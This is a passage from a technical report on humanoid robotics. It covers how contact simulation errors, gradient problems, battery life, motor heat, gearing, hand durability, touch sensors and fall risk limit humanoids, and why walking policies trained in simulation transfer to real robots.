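How much these errors matter depends on the task. Le Lidec and colleagues also simulated a four-legged robot. The choice of contact model hardly affected its speed on flat ground with good grip, where its feet mostly stuck, but made a large difference on bumpy, slippery ground. Walking on an ordinary floor is therefore fairly easy to simulate. Rolling a pen between the fingers is much harder, because the contacts constantly slide and break.

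### When the shape is wrong

Checking for collisions is fast when shapes are convex, so simulators build hollow objects such as baskets out of convex pieces. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious fault in how the physics engine PhysX handles some of these pieces. In one test, a policy put a can in a basket and let go. PhysX wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall and pushed the two apart in a single step. The can shot out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark counted this as a failure by the policy.

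On five tasks involving thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included a false push of this kind. When the researchers replayed the same motions with the push limited, the success rate rose only from 83 to 87 percent, so the push didn't cause all of those failures. They traced the false pushes to a fixed threshold in the software. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before.

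In this case the simulator made the policy look worse than it was, and changing one number fixed the problem. So a failure in simulated handling doesn't necessarily mean that the simulator lacks some physics. The researchers also placed the can in the basket at 300 slightly different positions, with no robot involved. The can flew out in 91 percent of them in PhysX, with the benchmark's settings, and in 5 percent in MuJoCo. MuJoCo did better because its soft contacts separate overlapping objects gradually, though the same softness can loosen a grip.

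Other gaps are harder to close by changing a setting. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists effects that most simulators simplify or leave out, including the deformation of soft materials, varying friction and rolling resistance. A more detailed model could include these effects, but someone would have to measure them for each object, and the simulation would run more slowly.

### Why gradients fail at a contact

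Abrupt changes also interfere with training a policy by following a gradient, which shows how a small change to the policy would affect the result. Some simulators can calculate this gradient, and following it should be much faster than trying random changes.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, show how this can go wrong when the goal is to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. Over a range of low throws, the ball hits the wall, and changing the throw slightly doesn't change the distance. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show that a higher throw would clear the wall. Averaging the gradients of many throws doesn't help, because each one misses the sudden jump in distance at the top of the wall. The gradients may even agree closely, which makes a wrong answer look reliable. Comparing the distances of randomly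 varied throws reveals the jump, but often takes more attempts.

Softer contact makes gradients more useful but the simulation less realistic. Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another to a target, with a spring representing the contact. Gradients worked better than random variation when the spring was soft, and worse when it was 100 times stiffer. In a simple tennis game, a policy trained on gradients still missed many of the balls. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) also describes gradients becoming noisier as the simulated contact becomes more realistic.

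This problem is milder for landing software, because its linear approximations of air drag stay accurate for some distance around the planned path. For a robot handling an object, a linear approximation made near a contact can fail as soon as the robot makes another contact.

Researchers have found partial remedies for bad gradients. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) softens the gradients so that they can guide a hand towards an object it isn't touching, where the gradient would otherwise be zero. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, found that controlling the noise often matters more in practice than detecting the jumps. Bad gradients are also a weakness of only one training method. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves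 by trial and error, can work without the simulator's gradients if it has enough attempts.

### Cloth, cables and liquids

Most of the theory so far assumes rigid objects, each with six degrees of freedom. A towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points has 7,500 degrees of freedom, and any part of it can touch any other part. A cable can loop over itself, and it buckles when pushed from one end. Liquid can split and merge. A robot pouring soup needs to know where the soup will go, while engineers landing a booster mainly need to know how sloshing propellant affects the rocket's balance.

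Simulators often leave out the hardest part, the contact between the fingers and the material. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the SoftGym simulator represents cloth, rope and liquids as particles but simplifies grasping by attaching particles to the gripper or moving the object directly. Training this way doesn't test whether the cloth would slip. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) warns that a simulator may support cloth even though no one has tested whether folding learned in it works on a real robot. Researchers also have to measure the material and model how it rubs against itself.

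Even so, Understanding AI describes folding a shirt as mundane for today's robots, although it seemed basically impossible five years ago. If the theory of cloth has such large gaps, robots must be folding shirts without a complete theory.

### Doing without an exact model

One way to manage is to blur the contact on purpose. Pang and colleagues replace the function $f$, which gives the next state of the hand and object, with an average over small random nudges $w$:

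$$f_\rho(x) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \rho}\,[\,f(x+w)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the current state and $\rho$ describes how large the nudges are likely to be. Suppose a finger is just short of touching a ball. In the exact model, a tiny movement of the finger has no effect on the ball. In the averaged model, the finger behaves as if it could push from a short distance away, because some of the nudges reach the ball. The planner can therefore calculate that moving closer would help.

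Pang and colleagues proved that, for simple systems, this averaging is equivalent to smoothing the contact equations directly. They also attribute reinforcement learning's ability to handle contact to this averaging, since the method averages the results of random variations.

Their planner uses the smoothed model to decide where to move and an unsmoothed one to calculate what happens, and it never has to list the contact combinations. It successfully planned how a simulated hand could turn a ball, place a pen, open a door and pick up a plate by pushing it against a wall. Planning took between 12 seconds and nearly three minutes, depending on the task and the smoothing method. In a separate test of turning a ball, without the wider search, the remaining error score was 5.8 with smoothing and 44.7 with exact gradients.

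The researchers then carried out plans without feedback. Two real robot arms turned a bucket by 180 degrees with little error. The hand did worse when they ran its plans in a more realistic simulator. Small differences in timing made fingers miss their contacts. Plates fell and balls rolled off the palm. Smoothing makes finding a plan practical, but the robot still has to correct its movements while following the plan.

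Another approach, called domain randomization, is to train a policy on many possible versions of the physics. *Closing the Reality Gap* used it for a robot hand with 12 degrees of freedom, varying friction, damping and bounciness during training. The paper also reports that the contact points and forces in the simulator closely resembled those on the real hand. In the pinch-grip example, a policy trained with friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.6 could not assume the coefficient was 0.5, so it would have to squeeze hard enough for 0.3 or react to slipping. But it could not hold an object that slips at every force the object can withstand.

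Simulators may also not need to model contact as accurately as the theory suggests. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which eight of ten policies trained in the best-matching simulator achieved a real grasp, while none trained in the worst-matching one did. However, the matching mainly concerned the robot's own motion, and the contacts were still made of simple shapes.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer broader evidence in *Genie Sim Benchmark*. They trained policies on data from real robots, then ran each one both on a real robot and in their simulator. They tested 22 pairings of robot and task, including some that involved handling towels and clothes. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by 0.04 on average, where a perfect score is 1. For 14 of the pairings, they also measured the real machine and adjusted the simulator to match it (system identification).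 The match was already good before this adjustment, which cut the average difference from 0.055 to 0.044.

This is strong evidence that simulators can predict handling, although the developers were testing their own simulator. The result only covers evaluation, though, because the policies had learned from real robots. A simulator accurate enough to evaluate a policy may not be accurate enough to train one, because a policy in training tries many more strange movements and can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

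Physical Intelligence's robot learned its household tasks without being given a contact model. People don't calculate friction coefficients either. They feel a glass begin to slip and grip it more tightly. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that people also feel resistance when they open a bottle, but according to the magazine, most humanoids still don't. Human skill is therefore good evidence that a hand can work without an exact model, but weaker evidence that it can also work without a sense of touch.

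## Measurements of batteries, motors, hands and touch sensors

Batteries, motors and hands all limit today's humanoids, but some of these limits are much closer to being solved than others. Factories can already work around short battery life, and motors are improving. Making hands durable and legs safe for people to stand next to is harder.

### Battery life and the working day

The battery maker LG Energy Solution says most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while an industrial shift lasts eight to twelve (Hawkins, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Batteries*).

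Manufacturers' own numbers are similar. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* lists a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery and five hours of running time for Figure 03, the company's latest humanoid, which is an average of 460 watts. Unitree quotes 0.972 kilowatt-hours and about three hours for its full-sized H2 Plus, or about 324 watts. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) lists a 421-watt-hour battery for the smaller G1, and MIT, which owns one, lists a running time of two hours, or about 210 watts. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists a running time of four hours for Atlas, or two with heavy lifting, but no battery capacity.

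These robots waste little energy. A person doing physical work also uses a few hundred watts, but a kilogram of body fat stores about 9 kilowatt-hours, while a kilogram of lithium-ion battery pack stores roughly 0.2. At that density, Figure 03 would need about 18 kilograms of battery to work for eight hours and 28 kilograms for twelve. Figure says the robot weighs only 61 kilograms, and the extra battery weight would increase its power use.

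Makers therefore recharge the battery during the shift or swap it. The share of the day a robot can work is

$$\frac{t_{\text{work}}}{t_{\text{work}} + t_{\text{stop}}}$$

where $t_{\text{work}}$ is the working time per charge and $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time needed to recharge or swap. Figure 03 charges at 2 kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 2.3 / 2 = 1.15 hours, or 69 minutes. In an eight-hour shift, it could work for five hours, charge, and work for another 1.85 hours, a total of 6.85. The same calculation for other robots gives:

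| Robot | Work per charge | Stop | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 2 hours | 94 minutes to charge | 56% |
| Figure 03 | 5 hours | 69 minutes to charge | 81% |
| Digit 5 | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes to charge | 91% |
| Atlas, heavy lifting | 2 hours | 3 minutes to swap | 98% |
| Atlas, normal use | 4 hours | 3 minutes to swap | 99% |

Running time on one charge is a poor measure of a robot's usefulness, as the Digit 5 numbers in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) show. In 2025 Agility Robotics advertised a Digit battery that lasted up to four hours, and the new one lasts less than half as long. But the ratio of working time to charging time rose from 2:1 to 10:1, according to *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, so the new robot should work more than 20 hours a day.

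Digit 5 has to charge at ten times its average draw to replace 90 minutes' worth of energy in nine minutes. If it averages 500 watts, that is 5 kilowatts, and a warehouse with 150 robots would need 750 kilowatts if they all charged together. Staggering the charging would cut this to about 70 kilowatts. Boston Dynamics considered fast charging for Atlas but chose battery swapping, partly because of the power a fleet would need. A robot working around the clock would also need more than 5,000 charges a year, while many energy-dense lithium-ion cells lose a fifth of their capacity within about 1,000 charges. Other chemistries last longer, but McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* notes that the safer, longer-lived ones hold less energy.

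A humanoid's battery also has to deliver sudden bursts of power. Hawkins explains that walking, balancing and lifting put load on many motors at once, and if the battery's voltage drops too far, the robot's electronics can cut out. A battery designed only to store as much energy as possible may therefore be a bad choice.

All these figures come from manufacturers, and Digit 5 will not ship until 2027 (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). Even so, battery swapping needs no new chemistry. A factory can buy spare batteries, and a household robot can charge while nobody needs it. Better batteries would help most where a robot has to work far from a charger.

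### Strong motors get hot

Torque density is the torque, or turning force, that a motor produces per kilogram. High torque density matters in a humanoid because the motors in the lower joints have to move the ones further up. Unitree quotes a peak of 189 newton metres per kilogram for its H1. The strongest leg joints of the H2 Plus reach 360 newton metres of torque, more than most people can produce at the knee.

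But a motor can't sustain its peak torque for long. Torque is proportional to the current $I$, and the heat in the windings rises with the square of the current:

$$P_{\text{heat}} = I^2 R = \left(\frac{\tau}{k}\right)^2 R$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, $R$ is the electrical resistance, and $k$ is the torque the motor produces per ampere. Doubling the torque quadruples the heat, even if the robot is standing still holding a box and doing no mechanical work.

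The H2 Plus can lift about 15 kilograms with one arm at its peak, but only about 7 kilograms continuously. With its 69-centimetre arm stretched out straight, 15 kilograms puts a torque of

$$15 \times 9.81 \times 0.69 \approx 102 \text{ newton metres}$$

on the shoulder, against 47 for 7 kilograms. Ignoring the weight of the arm, the heavier load produces about 4.6 times as much heat. Atlas can lift 50 kilograms for a moment and 30 kilograms for longer, which by the same reasoning is a factor of 2.8.

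This may be why the G1, according to the analyst cited earlier, has to rest for 10 minutes after five to 15 minutes of work. At that rate, it works between a third and three fifths of the time. If the motors are overheating, and they produce no heat while resting, the robot would have to shed 1.7 to 3 times as much heat to work without stopping. Its battery would allow two hours of continuous work, so heat would be the tighter limit.

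Cooling affects the shape of the whole robot. Chris Thorne, who leads the Atlas hardware team at Boston Dynamics, said in a company webinar that the team wanted to avoid putting fans on the motors, so it covered the limbs with metal fins. But the fins get hot, and people could trap their fingers between moving parts, so the designers aimed for gaps of at least an inch. Because the same motor appears in several joints, a small increase in its thickness can add four times as much to the robot's height.

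Thorne also said that the company's own actuators, which combine a motor and gears, perform two to five times better than any it could buy, depending on the measure. He didn't publish the measurements, and the company has a reason to choose flattering ones. Still, an improvement of that size from better design suggests that motors can still improve without a new principle.

### Gears make a robot stiff

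A small electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, so most robots put gears between the motor and the joint. With a gear ratio of $N$, the joint turns at $1/N$ of the motor's speed and, ignoring friction, with $N$ times its torque. The motor therefore needs only $1/N$ of the current to hold the same load and produces $1/N^2$ of the heat.

Gears also make the joint harder to push. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, turns $N$ times as fast as the joint. If the rotor's inertia is $J$ and the joint turns at speed $\omega$, the rotor's energy is

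$$\tfrac{1}{2} J (N\omega)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} (N^2 J)\,\omega^2$$

Anything that hits the arm therefore feels the rotor's inertia multiplied by $N^2$. Engineers call this reflected inertia.

A 2-kilogram forearm 30 centimetres long might have an inertia of about 0.06 kilogram metres squared around the elbow. If the motor's rotor has an inertia of 0.0001 in the same units, the motor adds 0.01 at the elbow with a gear ratio of 10, and the wrist hits an obstacle like a mass of about 0.8 kilograms. With a ratio of 100, the motor adds 1.0, and the wrist hits like a mass of nearly 12 kilograms. Software can make the arm yield after it detects the collision, but the force in the first few milliseconds depends on the hardware.

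For a given motor and output torque, doubling the gear ratio cuts the heat to a quarter but makes the reflected inertia four times as large. Their product stays the same, so only a better motor can reduce both. A larger motor with less gearing can help, but it weighs more and its rotor has more inertia. High gear ratios also usually add friction, which makes it harder to estimate fingertip force from motor current.

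Muscles avoid this problem because they pull on the bones through tendons, without a fast-spinning rotor. A relaxed arm swings freely, and a person can stiffen it by tensing opposing muscles. Brooks adds that tendons store energy in one step and return it in the next, while today's humanoids have very stiff structures and keep their balance by using powerful motors to add energy. Muscles have weaknesses too, and people also get tired holding a box.

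A person writing for Agility replied in the comments under Brooks's essay that older versions of Digit had fibreglass springs, but that better control now lets motors imitate springs. This works for slow pushes and much of walking. The reflected inertia remains in a sudden collision, so a humanoid that works in contact with people needs low gear ratios, soft padding, slow movements or a combination of these. Engineers know how to do all three, but each reduces strength or speed to some degree.

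### Why hands are the hardest part to build

On Tesla's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Musk said that the forearm and hand were harder to engineer than the rest of Optimus's electrical and mechanical parts, as Teslarati reported in *Tesla is stumped on how to engineer this Optimus part*. The number of joints in a hand may be part of the reason. Unitree's H2 Plus has 75 degrees of freedom when fitted with its optional Sharpa hands, and 44 of them are in the hands. Each of those joints has to fit into a small space, survive knocks and move precisely.

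Robot hands are also heavy. A Sharpa hand weighs 1.3 kilograms, about three times as much as a human hand, and the arm has to carry it all day. Tesla also tried putting the motors inside the hand at first, and Musk said the result was "giant hands that look weird." Human hands are slim because most of the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm.

Tesla's newer design copies this arrangement. According to DROIDS Newsletter's *The Forearm Is the New Hand*, the hand has 22 degrees of freedom, roughly four per finger. Motors in the forearm pull three thin cables, or tendons, per finger. A tendon can pull but not push, so three of them can't control four joints independently. Some joints must move together, as the last two joints of a human finger usually do, or rely on springs.

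The tendons have to cross the wrist, which bends in two directions. Friction reduces the tension in a cable that passes around a curve:

$$T_{\text{out}} = T_{\text{in}}\, e^{-\mu\theta}$$

With a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.1 and a bend $\theta$ of 90 degrees, the cable loses about 15 percent of its tension. The force at the fingertip can therefore change when the robot bends its wrist, even if the motor pulls just as hard. Tesla's patent application describes curved guides that rearrange the cables inside the wrist to reduce friction and stop one finger's movement from pulling on another finger.

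Cables also stretch. If a tendon acts one centimetre from the centre of a joint, a stretch of one millimetre turns the joint by about 6 degrees and moves the tip of a nine-centimetre finger 9 millimetres out of place. Sensors on the joints can measure this error so that the controller can correct it, but they add wiring to the most crowded part of the robot.

A patent application shows what Tesla's engineers think the problem is, but doesn't show that the hand works. The newsletter describes Optimus as "mired in delays", and Teslarati suggested that an earlier version shown in public probably had mannequin hands. Musk has also said that nobody makes tendon parts of this kind at scale, so Tesla can't simply order them and has a manufacturing problem as well as a design problem.

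### How long a hand lasts

A hand that closes every 10 seconds, 20 hours a day, closes about 2.6 million times a year. Brooks, who has sold thousands of robots to factories, writes that nobody has made jointed fingers with the strength, toughness and lifetime that industry needs. The standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than a thousand varieties of it.

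Brooks wrote this in 2025, and it still partly applies to newer robots. Digit 5 can use a five-fingered hand or swap it for a paddle, a pincher or a claw. Swapping makes sense in a factory, where one tool may suit a job better than fingers, but it departs from the aim of building one hand that does everything. Unitree lists the force, speed and precision of the Sharpa hand, but not how many times it can close before it wears out.

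Sacra's *Figure's Vertical Integration Enables Rapid Iteration* reports that in a trial at a BMW factory, Figure identified a problem with the forearm after more than 1,250 hours, during which its robots loaded over 90,000 parts. A factory running one eight-hour shift on weekdays reaches 1,250 hours in about seven months. This isn't a measured lifetime, because the fault may have appeared earlier and other parts may last much longer. The trial does show that the forearm can cause trouble even when robots only load parts.

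A short life would matter less if hands were cheap. If a pair cost $10,000 and lasted 1,250 hours, it would add $8 to the cost of each hour of work. That is more than a quarter of the $30 an hour that Agility uses as the full cost of a human worker, according to The Robot Report. By comparison, *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026) puts the parts for a complete Digit 4 at $125,000, which would be $6.25 an hour over 20,000 hours.

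Making the hands last ten times as long, or cost a tenth as much, would bring the $8 down to 80 cents. Boston Dynamics is also trying to speed up repairs with limbs that a customer can replace on site. Building a light, jointed hand that survives millions of movements may take a lot of invention, though none of this needs a new scientific principle.

### Touch sensors are catching up

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, according to research Brooks cites. The best robot fingertips already match that fingertip count. The Sharpa hand has more than 1,000 pressure-sensing points per fingertip and can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, which is 1/300 of the roughly 1.5 newtons of weight each finger carried in the earlier pinch-grip example.

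Counting sensors overstates the robot's sense of touch, however. Human skin has receptors for steady pressure, stretching and vibration, and some of them respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. A sensor that measures pressure accurately may still miss a slip if it takes readings too slowly. The five fingertips also contain only about 5,000 of the hand's receptors. The rest are in the palm and the other parts of the fingers, which people use to hold a hammer or feel for keys in a bag.

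The amount of touch data shouldn't be an obstacle. Ten fingertips with 1,000 sensing points each, read 1,000 times a second, would produce 10 million readings a second. A 3-megapixel camera running at 30 frames a second produces 90 million pixel values a second, and robots already handle several cameras.

Robot hands also need touch sensors because their fingers are imprecise. The Sharpa hand can return a fingertip to the same position within one millimetre, but an error of that size was enough to crush the object in the pinch-grip example. To handle fragile objects, a hand with this precision can't rely on position alone and has to measure the force and adjust.

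Atlas now has touch sensors in its fingers and palms, and Figure 03's redesigned hands have cameras as well as touch sensors, according to Notebookcheck. Brooks argued in 2025 that nobody had built touch sensing good enough for human-level work, even in a laboratory. The new fingertips weaken his argument about the number and sensitivity of sensors. They don't show how well soft sensors survive rough work, or whether robots can learn to use the data, since companies have far fewer recordings of touch than of video.

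### A fall gets worse with size

Brooks's strongest objection to humanoids working beside people is that they fall, and the energy used to keep them balanced can then send a metal leg swinging. He estimates that a robot twice as tall needs $2^3 = 8$ times as much energy to stay balanced. Making a robot larger by a factor $s$ in every direction multiplies its mass by $s^3$, and Brooks reasons that the energy the motors need to produce the same acceleration grows equally fast. A robot 50 percent larger therefore needs $1.5^3 = 3.375$ times as much.

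The energy of the fall grows even faster, by another factor of $s$, because a taller robot also falls further. A robot twice as large therefore hits the ground with $2^4 = 16$ times as much energy.

Real humanoids don't scale this neatly. The G1 is 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. Enlarging it to the 1.8 metres of Unitree's H1 would give a weight of about 89 kilograms, but the H1 weighs only 47. Digit 5 is almost the same height and weighs 129. If the centre of mass is halfway up and drops to the floor, the energy of a fall is about

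$$E = \frac{mgh}{2}$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass and $h$ is its height. This gives 230 joules for the G1, 410 for the H1 and 1,150 for Digit 5. Designers can therefore do a lot by saving weight, but the heaviest robot on this list is the one its maker most wants to put near people.

Cutting the power usually makes a factory arm safe, but it makes a two-legged robot collapse. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company added an external safety controller to an early Digit, and the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a separate safety computer inside the robot and had the robot come to a controlled stop before the power went off. The company still kept every working Digit behind barriers.

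Digit 5 is Agility's attempt to remove the barriers. It detects people nearby and stops or sits down, and a supervisor can also stop it with a handheld device. Sitting reduces the danger from falls that Brooks describes, because a robot that is already low has less far to fall, but it takes time. If the robot needs two seconds to sit and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, it has to react when the person is about 5 metres away. The person covers 3.2 metres while it sits, and the robot's own height adds nearly 2 metres in case it falls forwards. In a busy aisle, it might have to sit for much of the day. According to Boston Dynamics, Atlas has a similar system and pauses until the person has passed.

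In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility says that working safely near people is a hard problem and that it has solved it. Agility promises a robot that shares a room with trained workers at a safe distance, which is a narrower goal than Brooks's of a robot that an elderly person can lean on. ISO 25785-1, the industrial safety standard for robots that have to balance, is still being written, and Unitree tells customers to keep a safe distance from the H2 Plus.

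Detecting people and keeping away from them requires better versions of existing technology. Nobody has yet shown how a full-sized biped that loses power while helping someone out of bed could avoid hurting them. That may require something new, such as joints that lock or lower the robot gently without electricity. Wheels and a heavy base would remove most of the danger, but the robot would be unable to climb stairs.

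## Experiments on walking trained in simulation

Training in simulation has worked better for walking than for almost anything else robots do. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly trained a legged robot's controller in a simulator, copied it to the real machine and seen it walk with no further training. A humanoid's legs are therefore much like a booster in that engineers can model both well enough for feedback to correct the remaining error. But the experiments also show that a policy can score nearly perfectly in simulation and still fall over on real ground.

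### How a policy learns to walk

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical version of the method, which the company used for its Figure 02 robot. A simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once, each with slightly different physical properties, and exposes them to different terrain, trips, slips and shoves. A single neural network controls all the copies. Many times a second, it receives each copy's joint states and body motion and sends commands to its motors.

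A reward function scores the simulated robot's movement at every moment of training. Figure's simulated robots scored higher for moving at the requested speed, using little power and coping with pushes. They also scored higher for moving like people in recordings of walking, because a policy trained without such a term can learn a strange gait that still scores well.

At first the commands are close to random, and the copies fall over. The training program compares what each copy did with the reward that followed, and adjusts the network to make the more successful actions more likely. Over many rounds, this increases the expected total reward:

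$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 decisions a second, a reward two seconds away counts for 37 percent of its value. The policy therefore learns to avoid a bad step even if the fall comes a second later.

Finally, engineers copy the network to the real robot. Figure ran the same network on ten robots without adjusting it for any of them, but published no success rates.

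The simulator produced years of experience in a few hours, and training has since become faster, as in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025). The open-source project *nanoG1* trains a walking policy for a simulated Unitree G1 in 58.9 seconds on one graphics processor, down from 6.1 hours six days earlier. Faster training lets researchers compare many versions of a policy, though it doesn't show that any of them will work on a real robot. Rocket engineers can also simulate thousands of landings, but they can't test each new version on a real booster the same afternoon.

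### Three remedies for the sim-to-real gap

The most obvious remedy is system identification, or matching the simulator to the real machine. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) call it "time-consuming and error-prone" in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. It also can't correct for effects that the simulator leaves out, such as play in the gears or wear.

Tobin and colleagues instead used domain randomization, varying the simulated images rather than the physics, in the hope that the real world would look like just another variation. They trained a network to locate simple shapes in crude computer-generated pictures with random colours, lighting and camera positions. Its average error was about 1.5 centimetres in real webcam pictures, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. Other researchers had already randomly varied the physics. In one experiment that Tobin and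 colleagues cite, a robot learned to pivot a tool in its gripper while the simulator varied friction and delays.

For walking, engineers typically vary mass, friction, motor strength and delays. If $\xi$ stands for one set of these values and $p(\xi)$ for the range they come from, training now maximizes the average reward over the whole range:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

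The range has to include the real robot, so the two remedies work best together. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator first and then randomize around the result. Many also give the policy a memory of the robot's last few movements, so it can infer whether, say, the motors are weak or the load is heavy, and adjust the robot's steps.

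Differences between real and simulated motors require a separate remedy. If a robot swings a 60-centimetre leg at 5 radians per second, and its motors respond 20 milliseconds later than in the simulator, its foot will be 6 centimetres from where it would be in simulation. The delay comes from software, electronics and mechanical parts that are hard to describe with equations.

*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) dealt with this on ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. The researchers modelled its rigid parts with ordinary physics, but trained a second neural network, called an actuator net, on data from the real robot to predict the torque each command would produce. They used this network for all 12 joints in the simulator and trained the walking policy there. On the real robot, the policy beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25 percent,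 and a policy trained the same way could get the robot up after a fall.

The following year, *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) tested ANYmal outdoors. Without camera input, the robot relied on sensing its own joints and movement. It crossed mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and rushing water, none of which it had encountered in training. This is some of the best evidence that a policy can cope with physics missing from its simulator, such as the behavior of mud.

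### Results on real humanoids

A humanoid is harder to balance than a four-legged robot, but recent studies show that walking learned in simulation also transfers to real humanoids. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), researchers trained a Unitree G1 in simulation to find footholds with a depth camera, then tested it on a real course without further tuning. It succeeded in all ten trials on stepping stones, and in nine of ten each on stairs, gaps and balance beams. With 40 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from 80 to 97 percent. The researchers did not test the policy outdoors, on stones of different heights or on any other robot.

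*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) is more useful for judging simulators because it gives both simulated and real results for two versions of a policy. Only one version had learned to keep the robot's feet away from edges.

| Terrain | With edge training, simulated | With edge training, real | Without it, simulated | Without it, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 10/10 | 100% | 8/10 |
| Stairs down | 99.95% | 10/10 | 99.82% | 6/10 |
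| Deep gap | 100% | 8/10 | 99.94% | 3/10 |

In simulation, the policies with and without edge training succeeded about equally often. On the real robot, the policy with edge training succeeded in 28 of 30 trials and the one without it in 17. The two did differ in simulation on how much of the foot landed on solid ground at the gap, where the policy with edge training scored 0.84 and the other 0.21. A simulated foot can apparently stand on a rim that a real foot slips off. Even in walking, then, success rates in a simulator are a poor guide to transfer when the task depends on details of contact.

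Domain randomization can also leave a policy unprepared for simulator errors that nobody thought to include. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three training methods on a humanoid called TOCABI. All three produced policies that could walk on uneven, slippery laboratory floors. The researchers then altered the robot so that it no longer matched the simulator. On rough ground, every policy trained with ordinary domain randomization fell, while every policy trained with disturbances to the joint torques kept walking. The third method had mixed results. Disturbing the torques probably helps because many different faults in a robot's body result in the wrong torque at a joint.

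*AGILE* (2026) reported similar problems in transferring five humanoid skills, including standing up and dancing, from simulation to real robots. The main ones were inaccurate models of motors and contact, and policies that commanded movements real motors couldn't follow. Domain randomization and limits on abrupt commands were enough to fix them, though the team judged success mostly by watching the robots.

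### The balance layer in Helix 02

Companies now use this kind of training for the lowest layer of systems that do household tasks. Helix 02, which controls the Figure 03 robot, has three layers. The slowest layer interprets the scene and the instructions. The middle layer uses cameras, touch sensors and joint positions to choose a target for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer, System 0, turns these targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright.

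According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained System 0 entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments with extensive domain randomization. If each environment ran for one simulated hour, together they would produce almost 23 years of experience. The network is fairly small, with 10 million parameters. It learned by imitating more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, so engineers didn't have to write separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

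In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The task took four minutes and 61 actions, with no human help. The robot once closed a drawer with its hip because its hands were full. This is good evidence that balance learned in simulation can hold up during carrying and reaching, which constantly shift a robot's weight. Only the bottom layer was trained entirely in simulation, so the run doesn't show that the robot learned to handle dishes there. Figure published a video of the run but no success rate.

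### Why walking transfers so well

Walking involves few contacts, mostly of one kind. On open ground only the feet touch anything, and gravity presses them down. A leg that leans 15 degrees from vertical pushes sideways with about 27 percent of its downward force, so it needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.27. The foot sticks whether the coefficient is 0.5 or 0.8, so a simulator error of that size makes no difference. Unlike a hand holding something fragile, the foot doesn't have to avoid pressing too hard.

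The robot's body is also the same every time, and its maker knows the masses and lengths of the parts. When the body changes, transfer can fail. The AI consultancy ML6 fitted a G1 with hands larger and heavier than its original rubber ones. The walking policy that came with the robot kept it balanced while its arms hung down, but the robot lost its balance as soon as it raised them. Wear can also change the body. Understanding AI describes a fault in several of Agility's robots. A circuit board in the leg flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable, which made the robot fall. The leg worked again once it was straight.

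Most important, a walking robot can recover from many of its errors. If a push sends its body sideways at speed $v$, a simple model of balance gives the distance at which it should put its foot down to stop:

$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

With the centre of mass at a height $h$ of 0.66 metres, half the height of a G1, a push that adds 0.5 metres per second means the robot must step 13 centimetres to recover its balance. If the policy misjudges the speed by 20 percent, the foot lands less than 3 centimetres from the right place, and the next step can correct the error. A humanoid can sometimes recover even after it falls. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Lu, 2026) reports a controller that got the robot back up after 99.3 percent of falls. A booster can also make many small corrections, but it can't retry a failed landing, and a hand can make very few corrections before it drops the object.

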